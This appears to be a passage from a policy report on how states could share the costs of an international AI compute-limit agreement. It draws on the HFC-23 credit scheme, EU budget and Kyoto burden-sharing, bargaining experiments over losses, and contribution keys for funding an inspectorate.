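A scheme that paid companies to destroy the gas HFC-23 went badly wrong because it did not account for the difference between cost and value. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and it traps more than 14,000 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over a century, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*.

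The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let rich countries meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. A factory at first received 11,700 credits for every tonne of HFC-23 it burned, based on the official conversion rate.

Suppose a factory earns €15 million a year by selling 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 at €1,500 a tonne. If its waste gas amounts to 2% of output, destroying the resulting 200 tonnes of HFC-23 earns it 2.34 million credits. At €10 each, the credits are worth €23.4 million, more than the HCFC-22 itself. If the factory runs its process less carefully and the waste rises to 3%, the credits are worth €35.1 million. An incinerator costs a small fraction of that. These prices are illustrative, but they show why a company might make the refrigerant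 in order to earn credits for destroying the waste gas.

The scheme's designers had foreseen this danger, so they admitted only factories that had already operated for some years, limited the output that could earn credits to past levels, and allowed a waste rate of at most 3%. These limits stopped companies from building new factories to earn credits, but they also became targets for existing ones.

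The evidence that factories responded to the credits comes from their own filings. The campaign group EIA (2010) described two plants that produced less waste gas (HFC-23) for each tonne of refrigerant (HCFC-22) while they could not claim credits, and more once they could. At several others, annual HCFC-22 output matched the amount eligible for credits, but had previously been lower or more variable. EIA chose its own examples, but Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found from data on registered projects that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. Calel (2011) considered this compelling evidence that the safeguards had failed, after a debate that had been mostly speculation.

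The effect on the climate is less clear than the effect on behaviour. The limits also denied factories credit for gas they destroyed above the eligible amount, so across all projects the unearned credits and the uncredited destruction may have roughly cancelled out. But buyers still paid far more than the destruction cost. The sums were large, with just 19 such projects accounting for half of the mechanism's credits, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*.

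In 2011 the mechanism's board reduced the waste rate that could earn credits from 3% to 1%. In the example above, that would cut the factory's credit income to €11.7 million, still well above the cost of destroying the gas. The EU stopped accepting these credits in its emissions trading system from May 2013.

NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* proposed ending the overpayment and covering the actual cost of controlling the gas in every plant. A factory paid only what it costs to run its incinerator has no reason to produce more HFC-23. Governments later moved in that direction. The Kigali Amendment obliges parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, and the Multilateral Fund now supports destruction projects.

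### Measuring the loss, stopping the payments and checking compliance

The Multilateral Fund could measure losses closely because they were mainly spending on machines and training, which have a price, unlike the income a state would forgo under a compute limit. The EU avoided having to measure losses by using national income to decide which states qualified. It therefore pays some states that lose nothing and doesn't compensate rich states that do lose, but a government can't easily make its country look poorer to get more money.

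With HFC-23, by contrast, the recipient controlled the quantity that determined its payment. The usual protection against recipients inflating that quantity is an early cut-off date. The Multilateral Fund refused to pay for converting CFC equipment installed after 25 July 1995, so nobody could build a factory after that date to claim the cost of converting it. The date must come before companies expect to be paid, which is harder when governments negotiate in public for years.

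Payments have usually lasted longer than the loss that justified them. The Mediterranean programmes were to last seven years, but the larger structural funds had begun to pay for similar work before those programmes ended. Spain joined the euro in 1999 and still received transitional money from the Cohesion Fund for 2007 to 2013, long after making the budget cuts that the fund was supposed to ease. The Multilateral Fund has also continued beyond its first purpose, but with better reason, since the parties kept adding chemicals to the treaty. Its experts expect needs to fall to $600–700 million for 2033 to 2035. The Multilateral Fund limits each claim more successfully than the EU does, by paying for one conversion and a few months or years of extra running costs.

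Most conditions on EU money concern how a state spends it, but a state can lose Cohesion Fund payments for running an excessive deficit. The Council first used this power in March 2012, when it suspended €495 million intended for Hungary. It lifted the suspension three months later, before Hungary had lost any money, because the government had promised to cut its deficit. This suggests the threat can work, at least against a government that needs the money and can correct the problem quickly.

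The Multilateral Fund ties money to compliance more directly. In its larger agreements, it pays in instalments, requires proof before each one that the country has met its earlier targets, and can deduct a penalty if the country exceeds a limit. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million on such terms to close its CFC factories by 2010. Scientists later found that CFC-11 emissions had begun to rise again after 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Measurements of the air had revealed production that official reports did not show, though the firms responsible had not necessarily taken the fund's money.

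HFC-23 now poses the same problem, because the amount in the atmosphere implies higher emissions than countries report. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have too few.

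## How does sharing a cost differ from dividing a fixed budget?

Most EU budget disputes are about money that somebody will receive. Members of an agreement to limit compute would instead share a loss, mostly income they could have earned. The EU's experience may not apply directly to them, because under majority voting governments probably bargain over losses differently than over gains. The costs of an AI agreement also differ from a budget in ways that matter under any voting rule.

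### Dividing a gain by majority vote

In 1989, David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of dividing a fixed sum. A lottery picks one player to propose a division, and all the players vote on it. The lottery and vote repeat until a majority accepts a proposal.

Suppose three players divide a sum of 1 and lose nothing by waiting. Before each lottery they are in identical positions, so if a proposal fails, each can expect 1/3 on average from the next round. A player will therefore accept any offer of at least 1/3. The proposer needs only one vote besides its own, so it offers 1/3 to one player and nothing to the other, and keeps 2/3. In a group of five, it needs two other votes, so it offers two players 1/5 each and keeps 3/5.

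This result assumes that players ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If they can reward and punish one another for past behaviour, almost any division can be an equilibrium. Squintani notes in *Models of Elections* that the proposer's advantage is smaller if others may amend the proposal before the vote.

Real players behave roughly as the model predicts. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) analysed data from every majority-rule experiment on this model up to 2018. The most common outcome was a coalition just large enough to win, proposers demanded more than others, and most groups agreed without delay. But after a proposal failed, players retaliated in later rounds against the proposer and its supporters, which may deter some proposers from asking for too much.

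### Dividing a loss by majority vote

In *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses*, Kim and Lim (2024) kept the procedure but replaced the sum being divided with a loss. They compare dividing a gain to thirsty people having to share clean water, and dividing a loss to people who aren't thirsty having to share filthy water. A proposer always wants more of the clean water but can't do better than taking none of the filthy water.

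This limit on what the proposer can gain changes the result. With three players, a loss of 1 and no cost of delay, each player expects to lose 1/3 on average if a proposal fails, so each accepts any share of the loss up to 1/3. The proposer takes none of the loss and needs one partner, whose vote it can get in two very different ways.

The proposer can put the whole loss on the third player. The partner then bears none of it, which is better than an expected loss of 1/3, so the partner votes yes. If everyone plays this way, each player has a 1/3 chance of being the proposer and bearing no loss. Otherwise, it has an even chance of bearing the whole loss. Its expected loss is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as the players assumed when they voted.

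Alternatively, the proposer can charge its partner 1/3, the most the partner will accept, and leave 2/3 for the third player. A player's expected loss is again (0 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/3. This is the mirror image of dividing a gain, and Kim and Lim call it the most egalitarian equilibrium, although the proposer still pays nothing.

The proposer pays zero in both cases, so it has no selfish reason to prefer either. Any share between 0 and 1/3 for the partner is also an equilibrium. When the players divide a gain instead, the proposer keeps whatever it doesn't have to give away, so only one result is possible.

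Requiring unanimity removes most of the difference between sharing a cost and dividing a fixed budget. The proposer now needs the votes of both other players, and neither of them will accept more than 1/3 of the cost, so the proposer must bear the remaining 1/3 itself.

| Three players, no cost of delay | Proposer | Partner | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1, majority | +2/3 | +1/3 | 0 |
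| Loss of 1, majority, most unequal | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Loss of 1, majority, most egalitarian | 0 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| Loss of 1, unanimity | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

A veto protects a player less when delay adds more to the loss. If the loss grows by 20% after each rejection, a player expects to lose 0.4 in the next round and will accept a loss of 0.4 now. The proposer can then pass 0.8 to the other two players and bear only 0.2. If the loss grows by 50% or more, the proposer bears none of it, even under unanimity. The cost of limiting compute may well grow this way, because companies keep adding chips and contracts while governments negotiate. Whoever drafts the proposal would then have an advantage, even if every state could refuse to sign.

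A cap on individual losses can also limit how unequal the result is. In the three-player game without a cost of delay, if nobody can bear more than 2/3 of the loss, only the most egalitarian equilibrium remains. Kim and Lim suggest that such caps matter for climate change, where no single country can make all the necessary cuts. They also matter for compute, because a state can't give up more chips than it has or could obtain.

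### What players did with a loss

Kim and Lim tested the model on 271 students in Hong Kong, in groups of three or five, under majority or unanimity rule. Each player started each game with 400 tokens, and the group had to give up 50 tokens per member. Every rejected proposal raised this total by 20%. The students played 12 or 15 games, in new groups each time, and the main results come from the last five.

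Under majority rule, players put the loss on very few people. In groups of three, one member bore almost all of it, whereas the most egalitarian equilibrium would have given that member 60%. In groups of five, the approved proposals divided as follows:

| Who bore the loss in five-member groups | Share of approved proposals |
|---|---|
| Almost all on one member | 62% |
| Almost all on two members | 27% |
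| No member above the median share | about 11% |

Proposers took on almost none of the cost. In the five-member groups, 60 of the 70 approved proposals charged the proposer nothing. Nearly 80% of members voted yes, so the winning side typically had four members when three would have been enough. Seeking an extra vote makes sense for a proposer who is unsure how others will vote. Sparing a fourth member doesn't increase the proposer's own share, and the proposal can still pass if one expected supporter votes no. Charging a partner the most it will tolerate saves the proposer nothing and could lose the vote.

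Proposers paid much more when all members had to agree than under majority rule. Among proposals that passed in the first round, their share of the loss was about 27 percentage points higher in groups of three and about 13 points higher in groups of five. Their share was fairly close to an equal one, and well above the 20% and 4% that the theory predicts. Agreement took slightly longer, but still took fewer than 1.5 rounds on average.

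The players were strangers who couldn't talk, and they earned about $26 each on average. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, and a state that others had victimised could retaliate on another issue. Players also had no way to leave. The experiment is therefore better evidence about decisions an AI body might take by majority after states have joined than about whether they would join. If members could reassign compute quotas by a simple majority, for example, a coalition might impose most of a new restriction on one or two states.

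### A veto among players with unequal means

States differ much more than the players in Hong Kong did. In *An Experimental Game of Loss Sharing*, Gaertner, Schwettmann and Xu (2017) randomly assigned 5, 10, 15 and 20 euros to the four members of each group and required the group to hand back 10 euros. Players took turns anonymously proposing how to divide this loss, and all four had to accept. If they did not agree within 20 minutes, the computer chose one of their proposals at random.

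Of the 30 groups with unequal endowments, 21 reached an agreement. None of them put the whole loss on one player, and none divided it equally. The most common agreements were these:

| Loss of the player with €5 | With €10 | With €15 | With €20 | Groups that agreed on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, only the richest two players lose money, and both end with 12.5 euros, which makes the final amounts as equal as possible. In the last row, each player's loss is exactly proportional to what they had. In 14 of the 21 agreements, the poorest player paid nothing, and in 16 the richest paid at least half the loss despite holding only 40% of the money. In five other groups, every player started with 10 euros, and all five groups agreed that each player would lose 2.5 euros. So when everyone has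 a veto, players tend to share a loss about equally if they have equal means, and to put more of it on the rich if they don't.

That pattern may not hold for states, because the players had received their money by chance a few minutes earlier and had little reason to feel entitled to it. An American government would probably regard American data centres as something its companies had earned. Self-interest also affected what players proposed. Those with 15 or 20 euros proposed equal or proportional losses more often, while those with 5 or 10 more often proposed paying nothing themselves.

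Of the ten groups in which someone proposed that one player bear the whole loss, eight failed to agree and had the outcome decided by lottery. In one Berlin group, the richest player proposed three times that the player with 10 euros should lose everything, and the talks failed after 23 rounds. Gaertner and colleagues suspect that such offers created ill will. The rules may also have encouraged extreme proposals, because a rejected proposal could still be drawn in the final lottery. A player who no longer expected agreement could improve their odds of a good outcome by adding one.

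The failures are also consistent with experiments on dividing gains. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2015) found that first proposals fail more often under unanimity and in larger groups, which causes costly delay. A treaty that gives dozens of states a veto can protect each from an unfair share but still be very slow to negotiate.

### Money that the players produce

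In the basic model, players divide money they did not contribute, but EU members pay for the budget they divide. *Baron and Ferejohn Bargaining over an Endogenous Fund* (Baranski, 2022) reports an experiment closer to the EU's situation. Five players each had 50 tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund. The experimenter doubled the fund, and the players then divided it by majority vote.

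If players expected the usual bargaining, none of them should contribute. A player who puts in 1 token adds 2 to the fund, but on average gets back only a fifth of that, or 0.4. In fact they contributed more than players typically do when the fund is simply divided equally. They also divided it much more broadly than players who receive a ready-made sum:

| | Fund the players produced | Fund they were given |
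|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | 26% | 40% |
| Three members share everything | 30% | 80% |
| All five members get something | 56% | 10% |

The likely reason is that players who have contributed have a claim that others respect. This may partly explain why EU members divide the budget less ruthlessly than the basic model predicts, although the veto is a simpler explanation. A similar norm could help with a jointly funded AI facility, where members could point to what they had paid in. It would be harder to apply to a compute limit, because the safety that members produced couldn't be divided and each member would contribute by holding back.

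The EU budget is also only partly fixed, because governments negotiate its size as well as its division. Suppose a state provides 20% of the revenue and receives 10% of the spending. If the budget grows by €10 billion, the state pays €2 billion more and gets €1 billion back, so it loses €1 billion. The other states together gain €1 billion in cash. They could buy its consent with a rebate of €1 billion, but then they would gain nothing unless the new spending is worth more than it costs. That might be true of a cross-border power line, but not of a simple transfer between countries. This is why the payers in the current budget talks can trade a smaller total against larger rebates.

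### When the total depends on the terms

Governments know the size of an EU budget once they have agreed on it, but the cost of a compute limit would depend on which chips the members gave up and how the AI market developed afterwards.

Suppose two states, A and B, together have to idle 30 units of computing capacity. Each idle unit costs A 1 and B 3, because B's customers pay more. If each state idles 15 units, A loses 15 and B loses 45, for a total loss of 60. If A idles all 30, the total loss is only 30. B could then pay A 25, leaving A with a loss of 5 and B with a loss of 25, and both would be better off than under the equal division. No new division of a fixed budget can make both sides better off.

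This gives members of an AI agreement more to gain from bargaining than members dividing a fixed budget, but they might be unable to realize that gain. If A is China and B is the United States, the cheapest arrangement would leave all the remaining capacity with the United States. A government that cares about strategic advantage would probably not accept that for any plausible payment. The cheapest arrangement is more realistic among allies, or for ordinary computing capacity with little military value.

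The members also wouldn't know the total in advance. Suppose a state's loss is equally likely to be 5 or 35, and it joins in return for a fixed payment of 20, the average. If the loss is 35, the state is 15 short and may want to leave or renegotiate. If the loss is 5, the other members have overpaid by 15 and may resent it. The other members could promise to cover the actual loss instead, but they would then bear all the risk, and the state would have less reason to limit its losses by finding other uses for idle data centres. The costs of joint facilities can also be unpredictable, as overruns at the fusion project ITER show.

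### When only the loser knows its loss

Governments can check each other's payments to the EU budget, but a state seeking compensation under a compute limit would know much more about its loss than the states compensating it.

The danger is that members overpay, or that they refuse to pay and lose an agreement worth having. Suppose that a state's participation is worth 14 to the others. Its loss from joining is either 6 or 12, with equal probability, and only that state knows which. The others make one final offer:

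- If they offer 12, the state always accepts. They gain 14 − 12 = 2, and half the time they have paid twice as much as necessary.
- If they offer 6, the state accepts only if its loss is 6. They gain 8 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is 4 on average.

The others do better by offering 6. The state then stays out half the time, even though its participation would have been worth more to the others than it would have cost. Talking can't solve the problem, because a state with a low loss would always claim a high one.

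An audit could reveal the true loss. If the others knew it before making an offer, they would gain 8 or 2, an average of 5, so it would be worth paying up to 1 for an accurate audit. Some of the evidence already exists in contracts and accounts, but an audit can't establish how much a company would have earned from a model it never trained. The EU has a related problem with exaggerated veto threats, but there the government's resolve is uncertain and the size of the bill is not.

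### When a state can stay out and keep the safety

A player who bears the whole loss in this game has to accept the vote. Kim and Lim point out that everyone would prefer not to play, because the average result is a loss of 1/n. Their model assumes that something forces players to take part or gives them a benefit large enough to make up for the loss.

An AI agreement might have no such force behind it, so free riding would limit how members could divide the cost. Suppose a compute limit costs three states 9 in total and gives each of them 5 in safety, but a state that stays out still gets 4. To keep all three in, the agreement would have to leave each state with at least 4 after costs, or 12 in total, but it yields only 15 − 9 = 6.

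Suppose the members can reduce the outsider's payoff from 4 to 1, for instance by refusing to sell it advanced chips. Each state will now join if its share of the cost is no more than 4. The three could pay 3 each, or 4, 4 and 1. A majority could still favour itself, but it couldn't make one state pay all 9 without driving it out. The ability to leave therefore caps each state's share, but if the cap is too low, the members can't cover the cost.

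Kim and Lim mention another remedy, in which players agree in advance that anyone who refuses to take part will bear all the losses. A legislature can impose this rule on taxpayers, but governments can't impose it on a state that hasn't signed a treaty.

EU members have less reason to leave than parties to a compute limit would. A state that left the EU over its budget contribution would lose its automatic access to the single market, while a state outside a compute limit would still get most of the safety it provides.

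### When the talks fail

Under the EU treaties, if members haven't agreed on a new long-term budget framework when the old one ends, the spending ceilings for the old framework's last year stay in force until they do. Failure to agree by the end of 2027 would still cause trouble, because many spending programmes need new laws and the lump-sum rebates expire, but the EU would go on collecting and spending money.

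That means a state loses fairly little by vetoing a budget. If a net payer values a proposed budget at 9 and the continuation of the old ceilings at 10, it will block the proposal unless it gets at least 1 more, perhaps through a rebate. If the same state values an AI agreement at 9 and the race between developers that would follow failed talks at 4, it would accept the agreement without compensation, even with an extra cost of up to 5. A worse alternative can therefore reduce the payments needed to get a state to join, provided its refusal would cause the talks to fail.

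The alternative to an agreement also affects how two indispensable states divide the gains. Suppose an agreement is worth 14 to a leader and a follower together, while a race would give the leader 6 and the follower 2. The agreement creates a surplus of 6. If they split it equally, the leader gets 9 and the follower 5. If the leader instead expects 8 from a race, the surplus falls to 4, and an equal split gives the leader 10 and the follower 4. The state that fears a race less gets better terms, so each has an incentive to appear less worried than it is.

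The best experimental evidence on bargaining when failure is costly comes from Gosnell and Tavoni's *Bargaining in Climate Change Negotiations*, in which 336 people bargained in groups of six over how much wealth, and therefore emissions, each "country" could keep. Each group started with £100. In the first two rounds, its members had to limit their combined demands to 60% of that, and the limit then fell by 10 percentage points every two rounds, to 30%. If they hadn't agreed after eight rounds, each member kept only 10% of their initial wealth.

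Only 3 of the 56 groups failed to agree. On average, groups agreed after 2.3 to 3.5 rounds, depending on the version of the game. The failure rate was much higher in the loss-sharing game, at 9 in 30, where failure led only to a lottery over past proposals. The games differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the idea that a disastrous alternative makes people compromise. Delay still cost money, since a group that agreed in the third round kept at most £50, compared with £60 if it had agreed at the start.

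In most versions, two members were rich, with £30 each, and four were poor, with £10 each. Groups agreed fastest, after 2.3 rounds on average, when the poor members could first set a binding limit on their own demands. Agreement took 3.1 rounds without side deals and 3.5 when only the rich made one. With 10 to 14 groups in each version, these differences may be partly due to chance. Still, they give some reason to let states with similar interests settle a common position before a full conference.

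Governments negotiating over AI would know much less than the players in the experiment. They disagree about how dangerous a race would be, and some may expect to win it. In Gan's model, that expectation shortens the time a pause can last. The experiment therefore probably overstates how reliably the fear of failure would produce an AI agreement.

### How the EU divided its Kyoto target

The EU has also bargained over a cost. In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, its fifteen members promised that their combined greenhouse gas emissions would average 8% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. The protocol let them divide the cut among themselves. If they missed the joint target, each would be responsible for its own share.

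EU governments had begun dividing their joint emissions target before Kyoto. In early 1997 the Netherlands, which held the Council presidency, used a method developed at Utrecht University that split each country's emissions into three parts: power stations, energy-intensive industry, and everything else, including homes and transport. The researchers then calculated an allowance for each part, adjusting for differences such as climate, fuel mix and expected growth. Governments used the results as a starting point for bargaining. The provisional targets they agreed in March 1997 added up to a cut of only about 10%, although the EU was asking other rich countries to accept 15%.

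After Kyoto, the EU members had a smaller overall cut to make, but it covered six gases instead of three. Environment ministers renegotiated how to divide the cut and reached a final deal in June 1998, which became EU law in 2002.

| Member | Provisional target, March 1997 | Final target, June 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −30% | −28% |
| Denmark | −25% | −21% |
| Germany | −25% | −21% |
| Austria | −25% | −13% |
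| United Kingdom | −10% | −12.5% |
| Belgium | −10% | −7.5% |
| Italy | −7% | −6.5% |
| Netherlands | −10% | −6% |
| Finland | 0% | 0% |
| France | 0% | 0% |
| Sweden | +5% | +4% |
| Ireland | +15% | +13% |
| Spain | +17% | +15% |
| Greece | +30% | +25% |
| Portugal | +40% | +27% |

Measured in tonnes, the result looks almost as unequal as the majority votes in Hong Kong. Germany produced nearly 30% of the group's emissions in 1990, so its target alone accounted for about 6 of the 8 percentage points, and Britain's accounted for a little over 2. Cuts by other members roughly offset the increases in Spain, Greece, Portugal, Ireland and Sweden.

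It was probably much less unequal when measured in cost. Much of East Germany's heavy industry had collapsed after reunification, and Germany had already made well over half its cut by 1998. British power companies were replacing coal with gas because it was cheaper. Both governments could therefore promise large cuts that would have happened at least partly without a climate policy. The poorer members were allowed to emit more as their economies grew, which compensated them without any government having to pay.

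The bargaining also shows that a final agreement can be far from the formula. Austria's cut fell by almost half between the two rounds, while Britain, which chaired the 1998 talks, accepted a larger one. The new overall target alone does not explain either change. But the Utrecht method gave governments a common set of figures, which made extreme claims harder to justify.

The fifteen members met their joint target comfortably, with average emissions in 2008–2012 about 12% below the base level. The recession that began in 2008 helped. Some states, including Austria and Spain, emitted more than their targets allowed and had to buy credits abroad. Emissions trading also let companies make cuts where they were cheapest, so the original division had less effect on the total cost.

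The EU's 1998 agreement on sharing emissions cuts is a more useful precedent for a compute limit than the EU budget, but it was an easy case. Germany and Britain could make large cuts at little extra cost, and the joint target barely exceeded what those two could cut. No leading AI state is likely to have a comparable amount of compute that it was about to switch off anyway. The agreement therefore doesn't show that EU members could have divided a large and painful loss.

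### Which EU lessons still apply

The requirement that every government consent is probably the most transferable part of the EU's experience. It was hard to put the whole burden on one state in 1998, and in both experiments with a veto, players shared losses more widely than Hong Kong's majorities did. An AI agreement would start with the same protection, because no state has to sign. Later, members might want to make some decisions by majority so that one government couldn't block every technical update. They could still limit how much a vote can raise any one member's burden, or require separate majorities among the states that would gain and those that would lose, as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund does with donors and recipients.

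The EU's net balance, which is what a state receives minus what it pays in, would work badly as a measure of gains and losses under a compute limit. Suppose a state pays 2 towards inspections, receives 5 in compensation and gives up 20 in income. Its net balance would be +3, although it has lost 17 before counting any gain in safety. Net balances would make sense for a jointly funded research centre, where most of the cost is cash.

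Fixed rebates have a similar limitation. They suit a budget because members can predict roughly what they will pay over seven years. If the loss from a compute limit could double within a year, a payment linked to a public measure of the loss, such as the rental price of chips, would be safer. The extra emission allowances for poorer EU members work in a similar way. The measure would have to be hard for the recipient to manipulate.

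Apart from its budget rules, the EU has the advantage that its governments negotiate every month about farming, trade, migration and many other subjects, so a state that loses on one can expect a concession on another. In 1998, for example, a poor member that accepted a tighter emissions limit could still expect regional funds. The United States and China could link some issues in this way, such as tariffs and export controls, but they have much less reason to trust that a favour will be returned, so they would probably need to settle more of the compensation in the AI agreement itself.

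## How could the joint costs of an AI agreement be divided?

Even if nobody needed compensation, the members of an AI agreement would have to pay for inspectors, monitoring equipment and a secretariat, and perhaps for safety research or a shared computing facility. These joint costs may be a small part of the total, but an inspection body can't inspect if it runs out of cash. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned in 2026 that this could happen to it.

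### What the members would have to fund

Most of the staff would work on verification. If the members limit the compute that anyone may use, inspectors have to account for every stock of AI chips large enough to break the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses tools for this, including chip tracking and on-site inspections, but assesses only whether they are technically feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses cost but gives no figures. Equipment that identifies the kind of task a chip is doing from its power use or its communication with other chips could be "somewhat expensive" and take months to years to mass-produce. Giving inspectors access to developers' code is generally "extremely costly", though less so if the access is temporary.

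No sound estimate of the total cost is known, so the best guide is what existing inspection bodies spend. The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, which it calls safeguards. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) allots about €172 million to safeguards for 2026, out of a proposed total of €439 million. The agency has some 800 inspectors, who carry out almost 3,000 field activities a year, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column by two former Australian officials. The safeguards budget therefore comes to nearly €60,000 per activity, including equipment and analysis. An AI inspectorate of the same size would cost about 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026.

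AI inspections might cost less than that, because there are fewer organisations to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that oversight could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. But inspections might also cost much more. A data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes, so occasional visits might not be enough. The inspectorate would also have to hire engineers whom AI companies pay very well. The cost of monitoring also matters because, in Gan's model, a pause lasts longer when monitoring is cheaper.

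The cost of a joint AI laboratory depends on how large a model it may train. Developers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations chips perform. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several proposals to reserve large training runs for one international institution. A Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would develop all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over at 10²³ FLOP and also do safety research, but no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

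The Joint AI Safety Laboratory's compute ceiling is only slightly above the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Belfield's own proposal is a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to train the most advanced systems. A leading training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 8,000 times the laboratory's limit, and would need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Rich governments could pay for the laboratory out of ordinary research budgets, but a partnership training at the 2030 scale would be among the most expensive projects that states have ever shared.

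### Five possible contribution keys

Suppose inspections and a secretariat cost $200 million a year. If all 193 UN members paid equal shares, each would owe a little over $1 million. The United States could easily pay that, but it would be a serious expense for Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. Equal shares favour large economies, so small and poor states, which are the majority, would object. This formula is hard to manipulate because everyone can count the members, but states could still reduce their bill by joining as a bloc, as the EU's members did in the fusion project ITER.

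A key based on national income charges states according to what they can afford. The table applies the UN General Assembly's current *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) to the same $200 million.

| State | Share on the UN scale, % | Payment, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 | 44.0 |
| China | 20.004 | 40.0 |
| Japan | 6.930 | 13.9 |
| Germany | 5.692 | 11.4 |
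| South Korea | 2.349 | 4.7 |
| Netherlands | 1.298 | 2.6 |
| India | 1.106 | 2.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.574 | 1.1 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001 | 0.002 |

States with many data centres for the size of their economy, such as the United Arab Emirates, do well under this key. Germany and Japan might complain that they pay a lot to inspect other countries' developers. Governments compile their own income statistics, but few would understate them just to save on dues, because lenders and voters look at the same figures. Fast-growing countries have a different complaint, which is that their share of the dues rises. China's share of World Health Organization dues was set to rise from 15% to 20% with the new UN scale, and Beijing resisted a planned increase in everyone's fees, according to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

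Members could instead pay according to installed compute, so that those who create the most inspection work pay for it. If the United States had 70% of the chips that inspectors count, its bill would rise from $44 million to $140 million. It would object, and so would countries that host data centres for foreign companies, unless the chip owner's home country were charged instead. A more serious problem is that charging by compute gives every member a reason to hide chips, and finding hidden chips is the inspectors' main job. Manufacturers' sales records would be a safer basis for the charges than members' own declarations.

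Dividing costs by expected benefit would be difficult, although it sounds fair for a state that gains twice as much safety to pay twice as much. Nobody can observe how much a government values lower risk, and each would claim to value it little. Some would be sincere, because they doubt that frontier AI is very dangerous. States that admitted to being worried would pay for the rest, so they would soon learn to hide their concern.

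Under the last key, states pay according to their responsibility for risk, so those whose developers build the most dangerous systems pay most. This could encourage caution if the charge rose with the number of large training runs or failed safety tests. A charge for each reported accident would discourage caution, because developers would stop reporting accidents. The United States and China would object that other countries use their models too. They might also disagree with each other about which models to count. A country that started late would prefer to count all the models ever trained, while the leader would prefer to count only new ones.

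### Sharing the cost in layers

Members could avoid some of these arguments by charging each state only for the capacity it needs. For example, three states might have data centres of different complexity, so that inspecting them takes equipment costing 120 in state A, 60 in B and 30 in C. The most expensive set works in all three states and inspectors can move it between them, so the states need to spend only 120 in total, instead of 210 for separate sets.

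Each layer of the cost goes to the states that need it:

| Layer of cost | Needed by | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first 30 | A, B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| From 30 to 60 | A and B | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| From 60 to 120 | A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 85 | 25 | 10 |

This is also the Shapley value, which for costs is the average amount that a member adds to the bill over every order in which the members could join. Each member pays for whatever extra equipment its arrival requires. If C joins first, then B, then A, they pay 30, 30 and 60, in that order. If A joins first, it pays the whole 120 and the others pay nothing. Over the six possible orders, A pays 120 twice, 90 once and 60 three times, an average of 85. B pays 60 twice, 30 once and nothing three times, an average of 25. C pays 30 twice and otherwise nothing, an average of 10. Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen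 proved in 1973 that the two methods always give the same result for costs of this kind. They used the example of an airport, where a runway long enough for the biggest aircraft also serves the smaller ones.

An equal split would charge each state 40. For an income-based split, suppose A and B each have 40% of the three states' combined income and C has 20%.

| State or group | Cost of its own equipment | Layered split | Equal split | Income-based split |
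|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 85 | 40 | 48 |
| B | 60 | 25 | 40 | 48 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 40 | 24 |
| B and C together | 60 | 35 | 80 | 72 |

Suppose first that a state that stays out still has to buy its own equipment, perhaps because foreign chip suppliers insist on inspections anyway. It gets the same benefit either way, so the participation condition is met if its share is no more than its own equipment would cost. The equal split fails because C would pay 40 for something it could buy for 30. The income-based split passes for each state alone, but B and C would pay a total of 72, and they could leave together and buy one set for 60. Under the layered split, no state or pair of states can do better by leaving.

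The result changes if a state outside the agreement can rely on the others' inspections for most of its safety. Suppose membership, before any payment, is worth 90 more to A than staying out, 30 more to B and 5 more to C. Even the layered split then fails, because it charges C 10, which is more than C gains by joining. The Shapley value failed in Eyckmans and Finus's example for the same reason. But the three gains add up to 125, so the members can still cover the cost of 120. If they divide the surplus of 5 equally, A pays 88⅓, B 28⅓ and C 3⅓. A and B have good reason to accept this, because without C they would pay 90 and 30 under the layered rule.

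The layered rule suits equipment, software and training, which all members can share, but not inspectors' time, because an inspector who spends a week in A can't spend the same week in C. The rule also gives states some reason to understate their needs. If C persuades the others that equipment costing 20 is enough, its bill falls from 10 to 6⅔ and A and B pay the difference. The saving is small, but if C is hiding advanced chips, the inspectors may arrive with equipment that can't detect them.

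### How the UN and the nuclear agency set their shares

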